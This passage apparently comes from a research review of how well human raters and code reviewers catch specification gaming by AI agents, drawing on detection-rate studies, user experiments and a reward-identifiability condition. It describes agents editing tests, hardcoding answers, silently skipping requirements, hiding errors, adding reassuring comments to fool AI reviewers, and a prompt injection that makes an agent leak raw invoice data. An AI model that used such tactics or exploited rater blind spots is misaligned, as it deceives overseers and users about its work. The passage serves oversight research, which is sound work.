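A developer who knew what raters believed could correct for errors in those beliefs. Emmons gives the example of a rater whose screen swaps red and blue. If the rater seems to prefer blue, a learning system that accounts for the swap can infer that the rater prefers red.

Whether this works in general depends on how much the feedback reveals. Write the rater's beliefs as a matrix **B**, and let **Γ** be the matrix that adds up the rewards for individual states into a total for each run. Lang and colleagues show that raters' choices determine the true totals, apart from a constant added to all of them, exactly when

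$$\ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \mathbf{\Gamma} = \{0\}$$

Any change in the rewards that alters the total for some run must also alter how good some record looks. Otherwise, no amount of feedback can rule that change out.

Another of their examples meets the condition. An agent installs Python and may then install NumPy, a library for numerical work, which prints nothing when it installs successfully. A silent log could mean success, worth 6 in total, or that the agent never tried, worth 1. A rater who is 90% confident of success values the silent log at 5.5, and ordinary training then produces an agent that doesn't try to install NumPy. A system that accounts for the rater's 90% confidence can instead learn from unambiguous logs that stopping after Python is worth 1, then solve 5.5 = 0.9x + 0.1 to find that a successful installation is worth 6.

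The CUDA example fails the condition. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages, so the rater's feedback determines only an average value for the two kinds of success. A reward function could therefore score success with error messages switched off much higher and still fit every comparison the rater could make.

Lang and colleagues tried the correction in four simulated versions of these examples, all of which ordinary training got wrong. The correction led to the best behaviour in three, but they attribute one of those successes to luck because, according to their theory, the feedback was not enough to determine the answer. In the fourth, a version of the CUDA example, the agent still hid errors. The simulated rater's beliefs were known exactly, and a person's never will be. But if the condition holds, small mistakes about the beliefs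 cause only small mistakes in the reward.

Nobody assigns a probability to every possible sequence of 150 steps. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest a more realistic version in which people think in terms of features. For the date parser, these might be "reads offsets correctly" and "leaves the tests alone". A rater who likes the run with the edited tests believes both are present. If the learning system took this belief into account, it could credit working offsets and unaltered tests, and give no credit to the edit. The same approach covers raters who see the whole record but misunderstand it.

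Here too, the true reward is recoverable if the rater's beliefs about different records vary enough to separate the features. The model of the rater doesn't have to be exact, as long as it is flexible enough to represent whatever the rater might believe and value. Lang and Forré propose building such models from large pretrained AI models, whose internal representations may already contain the features that people use. They have not tested this proposal.

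Knowing what a rater believed about a particular run is difficult, because the same person may open the test file in one run and skip it in the next. Rating software could record which files each rater opened, but that record wouldn't show what raters assumed about the files they skipped.

Siththaranjan and colleagues offer a simpler method that needs no model of beliefs. Their reward model estimates a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single score, and a wide range is a sign of hidden context. When they favoured responses whose scores were reliably good, their chatbot reward model was much less likely to prefer harmful answers obtained through jailbreaks. The same approach might lower the score of an exploit that most raters like and a few reject outright, but it would not help with an exploit that no rater notices.

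### Showing raters more

The more direct remedy is to raise the detection rate, as the white lines did in the robot-hand experiment. If a better display raised detection of the subtle exploit from 10% to 50%, the reward gap would go from +1.45 to −0.20, and training would start to discourage the exploit. But detection has to cross the threshold separately for each kind of exploit, and a display that exposes edited tests may not help raters catch hardcoded answers.

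Emmons recommends tools that let raters investigate what an agent did on a computer or on the internet. Developers have to pay to build them and raters have to spend time using them, but he thinks the gain in reward could be measured against that money and time. Such tools would also solve the CUDA problem, because raters could check for hidden errors instead of guessing.

*RLHS* (2025) proposes showing raters the consequences of the agent's work before they judge it. A pretrained model simulates how a person would probably use the agent's answer and what would happen, and the rater gives feedback on the result. For the date parser, the rater might see a calendar program put a meeting at the wrong hour, which would expose the edited tests and the hardcoded answers without the rater reading any code. But this works only if the simulation includes a date with a time-zone offset. The agent in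 the silent substitution skipped offsets because they are rare, so a simulated week of ordinary use might not contain one.

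## How many defects people find when they review code

When a gamed run looks much better than the honest run it is compared with, raters must catch about 44% of exploits for training to discourage gaming. The best evidence on whether people reach such rates comes from code review, in which programmers check a proposed change for faults before it becomes part of the product. Researchers can plant known defects in the code and count how many each reviewer finds.

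### Early inspection experiments

In *A controlled experiment in program testing and code walkthroughs/inspections* (Myers, 1978), 59 highly experienced professionals tested a small program using seven methods. Those who read through the code found errors about as well as those who ran it on a computer. The number of errors found varied greatly from person to person, and some methods were better at finding certain types of error. Pairs who tested the program separately and then pooled their findings were the most cost-effective.

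In ordinary work, nobody knows how many defects the code contains. In *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) followed 88 inspections of new code at Lucent Technologies over 18 months. They randomly assigned each inspection one, two or four reviewers and one or two sessions. Neither the number of reviewers nor the number of sessions made a significant difference to the number of defects found per thousand lines, but they could not calculate detection rates without knowing the total number of defects.

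Researchers at Lucent considered estimating the total number of defects by capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals. For example, one rater might flag 30 gamed runs and another, working independently, might flag 24, with 18 runs on both lists. The second rater found 60% of the first rater's runs, so the 24 are probably about 60% of all the gamed runs, which makes the total about 40. The method failed at Lucent, partly because inspectors often found completely different defects. With gamed runs, the estimate would also be too low if neither rater could see some of the exploits, because those runs wouldn't be on either list.

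### The 15% figure

*Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, a 2015 paper by three Microsoft researchers, reported that only about 15% of review comments pointed to a possible defect. This mainly shows that reviewers also comment on many other things, as the Entropic Thoughts blog post *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* explains, but people often quote the number as if it were a detection rate. If a reviewer writes 20 comments and three identify bugs, the share is 15% whether the code contained three bugs or 30, but the detection rate is 100% in the first case and 10% in the second.

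The same post passes on a rule of thumb that, in the first hour of the day's reviewing, a reviewer finds roughly one defect every ten minutes if they read fewer than about 50 lines in those ten minutes. At that pace, a 300-line change takes an hour, and a rater comparing two such changes would need two hours.

### Security flaws, with and without a hint

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested how much difference an instruction makes. They recruited 150 developers, 71% of whom had at least three years of professional experience, to review 160 lines of unfamiliar Java code online, at their own pace. The code registered new users of a web service. The researchers asked everyone to assume that the code compiled and passed all its tests, so the reviewers were in much the same position as a rater who sees 40 passing tests.

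The code had two planted flaws. One could write users' personal details to a log file when a database error occurred. The other protected passwords with MD5, an algorithm that security experts have long considered broken. The researchers assigned each developer at random to one of four sets of instructions:

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the log-file flaw | Found the weak algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
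| Review the code | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Look for security problems, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Look for security problems, with a 7-item checklist made for this code | 41 | 46% | 68% |

(The paper prints 61% for the last figure, but its own count is 28 of 41 reviewers, or 68%.)

Braz and colleagues tested reviewers on two flaws. Taking the two together, the unprompted reviewers found 12% and the three prompted groups found 54%, a rate about four and a half times as high. They describe prompted reviewers as eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

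The checklists made no significant difference, even though the shorter one contained only items relevant to the code. The reviewers' explanations suggest why a simple prompt produced most of the improvement. Unprompted reviewers who missed the log-file flaw most often said they had been concentrating on something else. One had been "optimizing for code structure/readability/architecture instead of security". The only unprompted reviewer who found it worked at a bank that sends its staff warnings about this kind of mistake. Reviewers with the prompt but no checklist who missed the weak algorithm mostly said they lacked the knowledge to recognise it.

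A prompt can direct people's attention without giving them knowledge they lack. Even a rater told to look for test edits would have to work out the correct time before they could recognise the edit in the date parser.

Nobody reviewed a version of the code without defects, so the experiment did not measure whether the prompt increased false alarms. The volunteers may also have been unusually motivated, since only 165 of the 522 people who opened the experiment finished it.

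### Bugs in test files

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that reviewers discuss test code less than the production code it checks. This matters for specification gaming because when an agent games a task by editing tests, the evidence is in the test files.

In *Test-Driven Code Review*, Spadini, Palomba and colleagues (2019) measured how many bugs reviewers found in each kind of file. They had 92 developers each review one or two changes to a small Java game. Each change contained four or five bugs, nearly all of them planted, and two or three maintainability problems, such as a misleading name or a function that does more than it should. The reviewers were told to look for both.

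One group of reviewers saw the test code first and another saw the production code first, and both could switch between the two with a button. A third group saw only the production code. Reviews had no time limit and took between five and a half and just over seven minutes on average.

| Shown first | Bugs found in tests | Bugs found in production code | Maintainability problems found in production code |
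|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 40% | 28% | 8% |
| Production code | 17% | 33% | 21% |
| Production code only | – | 28% | 18% |

Showing the tests first more than doubled the share of test bugs that reviewers found. The small difference in production bugs found could easily be due to chance, but the drop in maintainability problems found was statistically significant. Reviewers in the two groups took about the same time, so seeing the tests first seems to have shifted their attention rather than increased it.

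The lower figure, 17%, is probably closer to normal practice. In a separate survey of 103 developers, only 18% said that they always or almost always start with the tests. Some considered tests less important, and others followed the order in which their review tool listed the files, which is usually alphabetical. One respondent said that "the longer you are reviewing, the more sloppy you get" and preferred to spend the careful part of a review on production code.

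In *The Effects of Change Decomposition on Code Review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2018), 28 developers and students reviewed either one large change to a game of about 3,000 lines or the same change split into two by topic. The session was meant to last about an hour, with no strict limit. Reviewers of the split version reported fewer false problems but found no more real defects.

### What these rates would do to a reward model

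Suppose that raters caught exploits as often as these reviewers caught bugs, and that a gamed run won 90% of its comparisons whenever the rater missed the exploit. Using the formula from the previous section, gamed runs would win this often against honest ones:

| Fault and conditions | Detection rate | Gamed run wins |
|---|---|---|
| Log-file flaw, no prompt | 3% | 87% |
| Bug in tests, production code first | 17% | 75% |
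| Weak algorithm, no prompt | 21% | 71% |
| Bug in tests, tests first | 40% | 54% |
| Log-file flaw, security prompt | 46% | 48% |
| Weak algorithm, security prompt | 61% | 35% |

Training would reinforce gaming in the first four rows and discourage it in the last two. The log-file flaw with a prompt is borderline. If raters also wrongly suspected 10% of honest runs, the threshold would rise to 50% and training would reinforce exploiting that flaw too.

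These are only illustrations, because security flaws differ from exploits and code reviewers differ from preference raters. But they show that modest changes to instructions or file order can shift detection rates enough to matter for training.

### How people review code written by agents

Much of the code that agents write gets no visible human review. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests that agents had submitted to popular projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code. A pull request is a proposed change that a project's maintainers can discuss, accept or reject. The results were:

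- 61.4% had no recorded review.
- 22.7% had reviews only from other AI agents.
- 15.9% had some visible human participation.

The last figure may understate human attention, because a maintainer can read and accept a change without commenting. It may also overstate that attention, because a person who wrote only "lgtm" ("looks good to me") or gave an agent an instruction counts as having taken part.

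People don't seem to neglect agents' work in particular. In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, humans visibly took part in reviewing about 30% of agents' pull requests and 31% of other people's, with unreviewed pull requests included in the totals. But 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were commands to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% of those on people's pull requests. Differences in the size or difficulty of the changes, which Duma and colleagues did not adjust for, might explain part of this.

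For *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) collected 278,790 conversations about specific lines of code from 300 projects, with data up to November 2025. In 6,519 of them, a person started the conversation by commenting on an agent's code. A language model sorted the opening comments by type.

About half of human reviewers' opening comments suggested improvements to the code's style, clarity or structure. Questions about the code's purpose, or why its author had written it that way, made up 31% of comments on human-written code and 17% on agent-written code. Comments that proposed a change without a question or criticism made up 12% of comments on human-written code and 33% on agent-written code.

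Reviewers therefore seem to question agents less and instruct them more, which could make some gaming harder to catch. Asking "Why did you change the expected times?" would directly address the date parser's test edit, and asking "Where do you handle offsets?" would expose the silent task substitution. Asking the agent to rename a variable wouldn't reveal either problem. But these studies count comments, not how many of the agents' bugs the reviewers missed.

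### A benchmark that gives humans 50% by design

Yang and colleagues built CRBugBench, a benchmark that seems to supply the missing comparison between human and AI reviewers. It contains 1,000 bugs from 98 open-source projects. An AI agent reviews the pull request that introduced each bug, without being told that a bug exists. The paper reports that humans catch 50% of the bugs, the best agent 71.9%, and the two together 82.1%.

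Humans score 50% because of how the researchers chose the bugs, so the figure doesn't measure how often reviewers catch bugs. About half came from review comments, so a human reviewer had already caught them. The other half got past review, and somebody reported and fixed them later. If the researchers had taken 800 bugs from review comments and 200 from later reports, humans would have scored 80%. The sample also leaves out bugs that nobody ever found.

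The combined figure depends on the same choice. The best agent, which used the model Claude Opus 5, found 64.2% of the bugs that had got past human review. Humans get credit for all of the others, so the total is

$$49.7\% + 50.3\% \times 0.642 \approx 82\%$$

The agent found nearly two thirds of the bugs in the half that human reviewers had let through, and it missed about a fifth of those in the half that they had caught. An agent got credit if the bug was among its five top-ranked findings, and wrong findings did not directly lower its score. Since every pull request contained a known bug, the benchmark does not measure a false alarm rate.

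### Should agents replace human reviewers?

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that agents should replace human reviewers for most changes. He says that agents can find defects, enforce style and explain code to the team more cheaply than people can, and that human reviewers can't keep up with the amount of code agents produce. His argument most relevant to raters is that human review of agents' code turns into rubber-stamping, because the code looks right, the tests pass and proper scrutiny takes too long. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new designs and code for which a named person is legally accountable.

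Braz and colleagues' results partly support the point about rubber-stamping. Reviewers who were not prompted assumed that the tests passed and missed most of the flaws. But a one-line instruction greatly raised detection, so poor human review is not inevitable. Monperrus also cites the Microsoft paper for the claim that reviewers rarely catch deep bugs, but the paper's 15% figure cannot support that claim.

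AI reviewers are improving quickly. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the best detection rate rose from 47.7% with a model released in February 2026 to 71.9% with one released in July. But performance fell by up to 25.5% on a company's private code, where fewer of the bugs were visible in the changed lines alone. Yang and colleagues conclude that projects should rely on agents alone only for narrow, low-stakes changes.

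Developers also seem to find agents' advice less useful. Zhong and colleagues found that projects adopted 16.6% of the code changes that agents suggested, compared with 56.5% of those that people suggested. This is weak evidence about the quality of the suggestions, because agents made more than three times as many and developers may have ignored some good ones.

For specification gaming, a greater worry is that AI reviewers sometimes rely on the author's claims about the code. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, all the models approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request description both stated its intended behaviour. Training with rewards from such a reviewer could favour reassuring comments. For example, the agent that hardcoded two answers in the date parser could add the comment "handles time-zone offsets" above them.

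The AI reviewer opened the file that contained the bug in 95.6% of runs and reported something about that file in 80.2%, but it correctly identified the bug in only 56.2%. Yang and colleagues don't give this breakdown for people. If human raters also miss bugs in files they have opened, a display that shows them the right file will solve only part of the problem.

Monperrus recognises the related risk that a model may miss the kinds of mistake it tends to make itself. To reduce missed defects, he proposes requiring agreement between several independent reviewers, possibly based on different models. This would help if the reviewers made different mistakes, but every model in the example above accepted the same misleading comment.

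### From reviewers to raters

The planted bugs in these experiments imitated accidents, and nobody adjusted them after seeing which ones reviewers missed. Training on human preferences does something close to that adjustment. It would favour the flaws that raters miss more often, as with the crude and subtle exploits in the previous section, so detection could fall from rates like the 21% for the weak algorithm towards the 3% for the log-file flaw.

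Preference raters usually get no hint about what to look for, so the unprompted reviewers are the better comparison. In the two studies with detection rates, reviewers read a few hundred lines at most, while a rater comparing two date-parser runs has 300 steps to read as well as the finished code. Raters' lack of context may be a smaller difference, since most or all of the reviewers were also new to the code they reviewed.

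Raters have some advantages over code reviewers. A reviewer sees only the finished change, but a trajectory may show a test failing, the agent changing the expected value, and the same test passing. Raters comparing two runs may also see that the other run left that test file alone, which is another clue. None of these experiments tested whether people notice such clues.

The easiest idea to borrow is to show raters the test files first and tell them to check for changed or skipped tests. This might help them catch test edits but miss more of the other exploits. Reviewers in Spadini and colleagues' study noticed fewer maintainability problems in the production code when they saw the tests first. Hardcoded answers can look a lot like maintainability problems, because the code passes the tests and just seems badly written.

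## Experiments in which people check an agent's work

Newer experiments, most from 2026, are closer to a rater's job than code review is. Participants judge an AI agent's work and can often also look through the agent's record.

### Silent defects in short Python tasks

In *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people who knew at least basic Python each completed six tasks with a coding agent, which wrote one function per task. Two functions were correct, two failed the automatic checks and two had a silent defect. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. They could not move on until the checks passed, but the researchers had told them the checks covered only basic functionality.

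Participants noticed the silent defect in 32 of 71 tasks (45%) and fixed it in 28 (39%). In the other four, their repairs failed. The first figure is closer to a detection rate. The share of silent defects fixed rose with self-rated programming skill, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced programmers, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

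The choice of defect made a bigger difference. Nine of 12 participants fixed a billing function that ignored refunds, but only one of 12 fixed a timetable function that merged back-to-back classes because it used "less than or equal to" instead of "less than". The researchers had seen no sign of this gap in their pilot sessions, so a developer who plants known exploits to test raters could also misjudge how hard those exploits are to spot.

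The researchers say that participants readily identified visible failures, but they don't report how often participants did so or how often they wrongly flagged correct functions. The visible failures were hard to miss because a comment beside the failed checks pointed to the problem and nobody could continue without a pass.

### Where the checking broke down

The researchers traced what participants did in each of the 71 tasks with a silent defect:

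| How the attempt ended | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a generic way | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect and misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but failed to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did something beyond the required checks, but often it could not have exposed the defect. Typical generic checks were rerunning the example supplied with the task and asking the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for. In the billing task, neither would necessarily have revealed that the function ignored refunds, and a test with a cancelled charge wouldn't have helped either. The test that worked was to enter a charge and an equal refund, which should add up to zero.

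One participant said of the supplied tests and the required checks that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". A rater who made the same assumption would also accept the date parser with hardcoded answers.

The five participants who misread the evidence had a different problem, since their own test had shown them a wrong result. A rater could similarly see the agent change two expected values at step 97 of the date-parser run and mistake this for a routine correction.

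Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested a very similar judgement. They asked 86 Python programmers to assess assertions written by a language model. An assertion is a line of code that states what should be true at a certain point, much as a test states an expected value. The programmers correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. Plain-language explanations did not help overall. A test edit replaces a correct expected value with an incorrect one, so these results suggest that many raters who open the right file would still accept the edit.

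### Confidence, time and recent failures

Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy in *Looks Fine to Me*. When participants missed a silent defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. A developer who discarded low-confidence judgements would therefore keep most of these mistakes.

Time spent on a task was more informative. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it, although some of the extra time must have gone to repairing it. They also typed for a smaller share of the time when they caught the defect, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye tracking and heart-rate data did not reliably distinguish tasks in which they caught the defect from those in which they missed it.

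Halfway through the session, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had done. Participants then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They made extra checks as often as before, but more of those checks addressed the actual requirements, and participants more often recognised what the results meant. One said the feedback suggested that "there might be a trap in the questions". Some of the gain may have come from practice. The result is still hopeful for raters, because developers could give them similar feedback on runs with known exploits.

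The effect of a visible failure seemed to wear off quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct function came in between. The second figure is weak evidence because only six people contributed to it. But if the pattern is real, it is a problem for preference rating, because gamed runs may come after long stretches of sound ones.

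### Reading the record of a browser agent

The Python tasks were short, and participants mostly worked from the code. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people reviewing a longer record. Their agent, Magentic-UI, operates a web browser and describes its actions in text as it works, with screenshots. They ran three studies with 12 participants each, all employees of a large technology firm.

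In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and could step in at any time. Leaving out attempts that hit technical problems or ran out of time, the person and agent together failed:

- one of nine attempts to put a particular pizza in an online shopping cart;
- five of ten attempts to list every tuna appetizer on a recipe site;
- ten of 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes.

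In the failed pizza order, the log was wrong. The participant had added two side dishes, and according to the log, the agent had put three items in the cart. The participant believed this, but the cart contained only two. The participant needed to look at the cart to catch the error, because reading the log more carefully would not have revealed it.

In six attempts at the aquarium task, the agent could not find the price for a child and used an estimate instead. This was something like a silent task substitution, though unplanned. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three reached the right answer.

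Some participants noticed a problem and accepted it. One saw that the agent had returned only five of the six tuna recipes and called the result "probably good enough". Another realised that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but trusted it anyway. This can be a sensible way for a user to save time, but a rater who does the same rewards the agent's shortcut.

Records often contain the evidence a careful reader would need to catch an error. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs, using a language model to annotate them. In 72% of the runs, the model found evidence against the error that had appeared before the failure. In most of those runs, no agent acted on it. A human reader could, but would first have to find it in the rest of the record.

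### Three ways to summarise a run

Participants found Magentic-UI's record wordy and repetitive, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter displays for their second study. The flowchart showed the agent's main steps in order. The citation display gave a short justification of the answer with links to screenshots. The specification display showed the requirements for a correct answer, whether the agent had met each one, and the agent's assumptions.

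Participants judged finished runs, with the full record available if they wanted it:

| Display | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each display was used with its own three tasks, so the tasks may explain some of these differences. The participants' explanations are more informative. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had approached the job in a reasonable way. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it shows the agent's plan but not how well the agent carried out each step. For the date parser, a flowchart might read "inspect the parser, fix the formats, run the tests" whether or not the agent had edited the tests.

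The specification display would work better for the silent task substitution, because a list that includes "reads time-zone offsets" would draw attention to the missing feature, and no step in the run would.

### Faster and more confident, but no better at catching errors

The third study tested a new display built around the specification list. It marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking on a requirement took the participant to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four runs with the ordinary record and four with the new display. Half of the agent's answers were wrong, and participants had about five minutes to judge each one.

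The researchers report their results as Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages as a fraction of the typical spread of the measurements:

$$g = J \times \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{new}} - \bar{x}_{\text{ordinary}}}{s}$$

Here s is the standard deviation, which measures how much individual results vary, and J is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples. Participants who accepted a wrong answer rated their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 7, at an average of 3.64 with the ordinary record and 4.82 with the new display. With s at about 1.34, the difference of 1.18 is 0.88 standard deviations, or 0.85 after the correction. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

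| Measure | Ordinary | New | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all answers | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when participants caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when participants missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The intervals are wide. The display may save no time, and its effect on misplaced confidence is only just distinguishable from zero.

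The small gain in accuracy came entirely from rejecting fewer right answers, not from catching more errors. The averages in the paper imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) with either display. They rejected two of 24 right answers with the ordinary record and none with the new display.

One likely reason is that the researchers, who added the ticks by hand, followed the agent's own account. If the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display showed a green tick. A rating screen built this way would put a tick beside "supports time-zone offsets" for the hardcoded date parser.

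Other work suggests that a good display makes a record easier to search. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people answered questions about agents' runs, such as what files an agent had produced. They were right 93% of the time with a purpose-built interface and 80% with a comparison interface. But they were given specific questions whose answers they could look up, while a rater looking for gaming doesn't know in advance which question to ask.

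### Steps that look harmless on their own

Readers can detect some misconduct only by connecting two distant steps. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) built an experiment around such cases in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file, and the agent later asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the request is forbidden only because of the data the agent copied into the file earlier.

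Eighty unpaid volunteers each approved or refused 12 requests, half of which broke the user's rules, in workflows of up to 12 steps. The researchers divided them among four displays. A refusal of a forbidden request corresponds to a detection and a refusal of a legitimate one to a false alarm:

| Display | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the request | 45% | 8% | 16 s |
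| Exact details of the request | 57% | 10% | 23 s |
| User's instructions and full log, in time order | 68% | 13% | 39 s |
| Same facts, organised around the consequence | 76% | 14% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the evidence. The last display added a sentence that connected the relevant steps, for example by stating that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. Its advantage over the plain log was 7.9 percentage points after statistical adjustment, but the interval ran from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 19.7, so the added sentence may have made no difference. It did not help when the violation depended on a chain of several steps, and participants approved seven of 30 such requests with either display.

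Unlike the ticks in the browser study, this display used a recorder of the agent's actions, not the agent's own account. A version for the date parser could show that two tests pass because the agent changed their expected values. The rater would still have to decide whether the change was legitimate, but would no longer need to connect step 97 with the passing tests at the end.

### Overreach in plain sight

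In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people with no background in software supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in one day. The assistant hid nothing. Eleven of the actions were necessary for the tasks the user had set. The other seven, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget, went beyond those tasks.

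The 34 participants who had to approve every action let through 40% of the overreaching actions and refused about 6% of the necessary ones. They approved overreaching actions more often when those actions sounded helpful. They approved an unrequested phone call to confirm a flight 88% of the time, but a public post about the user's trip 21% of the time.

Another group saw fewer requests because a language model had already approved eight of the necessary actions. Seven of the remaining ten requests were overreach. These participants still approved 46% of them, and the shorter list with a higher share of bad requests did not make people stricter.

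Some participants may have noticed that nobody had asked for travel insurance and approved it because they wanted it, so approval doesn't prove that they failed to notice. The same ambiguity would affect raters who see an agent replace the requested task with something that sounds equally useful.

Raters in a real job would also get tired, whereas Yan's participants finished in about 11 minutes. Software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar permission requests and giving up on reviewing the details because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information.

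### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

People who supervise an agent may also stop looking at anything the agent ignores. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 websites, each with one "dark pattern", a design that pushes visitors into choices they might not otherwise make. The 22 participants completed eight tasks themselves and watched recordings of Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, doing the other eight. They let the video play to show approval and skipped the task to show disagreement.

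Participants avoided ten of the 16 manipulations more often when they supervised the agent. The avoidance rate rose from 33% to 80% for a preselected consent box and from 45% to 82% for a confusingly worded question. It stayed at 100% for four manipulations and fell for two. The larger drop, from 40% to 25%, was on a site that made registration look compulsory.

Much of this improvement may have come from the agent. Tang and colleagues chose Operator because it had been the most cautious of six agents in an earlier test, avoiding 11 of the 16 patterns and stopping to ask the user about the other five. If it behaved the same way in the recordings, human judgement mattered most for those five patterns, where the avoidance rates under supervision were 82%, 80%, 50%, 33% and 25%. Participants also avoided some traps without recognising them, because they stopped the agent whenever it did something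 unexpected.

Supervising the agent narrowed people's attention. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone. Several had looked only at the product or browser tab that the agent selected. "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones," one said. Thirteen participants had to guess why the agent had made its choices, which took attention away from the website.

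A rater who follows the date-parser run step by step could make the same mistake. In the silent task substitution, the agent never runs the offset tests, so a rater who only follows its steps won't come across them.

### The missing experiment on pairs of gamed runs

No published experiment appears to have measured how often ordinary raters notice test edits, hardcoded outputs or silent task substitutions planted in long agent runs. None appears to have had people choose between a gamed run and an honest one, which is the judgement that preference training uses.

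Several studies include part of the design needed to answer this question. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, but it uses language models as judges and cautions that its figures do not show how likely a human monitor would be to detect an exploit. In one type of task, all 41 agreed cases of gaming depended on evidence in the trajectory rather than in the visible code, so a person who read only the code would have seen little evidence of gaming. The engineers who checked trajectories for Deshpande and colleagues knew what to look for.

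Studies that do use pairs don't test whether raters can detect gaming. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026) had three trained experts compare pairs of plans and programs for evaluating agents, with the agents' source code and execution records at hand. They took 68 minutes per case on average, but the pairs contained no planted gaming. *Aligning Agents via Planning* had two people choose the better trajectory in a sample of pairs that language models had already labelled. The two agreed well beyond chance, with a kappa of 0.71 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. But this doesn't show that they would detect gaming, because two raters who both trust the final report can agree by choosing the same gamed run.

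The existing results still allow a rough estimate of how well raters might do. Suppose a gamed run wins 90% of its comparisons when raters go by appearances. With each study's false alarm rate, the formula from the theory section then gives gamed runs a win rate of 59% for assertions, 53% for short permission requests, 46% for the ordinary browser record and 37% for the full permission log. Training would reinforce gaming in the first two cases and discourage it in the last two. These win rates are close enough to 50% that the display or the type of exploit could determine whether training reinforces gaming.

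The estimates are imprecise. Thirteen detections out of 24 are compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 72%, even before accounting for each participant giving several answers.

Real raters would probably do worse than the participants in these experiments in some respects. As in the code review studies, the faults were mostly accidents or simple faults planted on purpose, not exploits refined by training. In the permission and browser experiments, about 40% to 50% of the items were bad, and participants knew their job was to find problems. Most of the tasks were much shorter than a run of 150 steps.

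Paid raters might get training, feedback and more time, but they would also have far more runs to judge. Unlike users, they have to work out what was wanted from somebody else's request. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they also supervised agents by setting limits beforehand, planning the work with them and watching them do it, whereas a preference rater usually has only the finished run.

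None of these studies shows whether seeing two runs side by side would help raters notice gaming in one of them. A future experiment could first ask raters which run they prefer, then ask whether they noticed anything wrong. Answers to the second question would give the detection rate, and the preferences of raters who noticed nothing would show how much a gamed run's better appearance influences their choice.

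## What expert annotators find in long agent records, and at what cost

In most of the experiments above, people without special preparation caught roughly half of the errors. Experts with a list of known exploits and enough time should do better. Several research groups have had skilled people label agents' runs in detail, mostly to build or check automatic detectors. The results show how long careful reading takes and how often readers agree, but give only indirect evidence of how many exploits readers miss.

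### Reading every run

Deshpande and colleagues compiled TRACE, a dataset of 517 coding trajectories with 14 to 49 messages each, about 26 on average. An AI agent wrote the trajectories, instructed to let each exploit emerge gradually and keep it "subtle enough to require multi-turn examination". Three software engineers with at least two years of industry experience checked them for $20 an hour. Each engineer independently recorded whether a run was realistic, whether it contained gaming and of which type, and how hard it was to tell.

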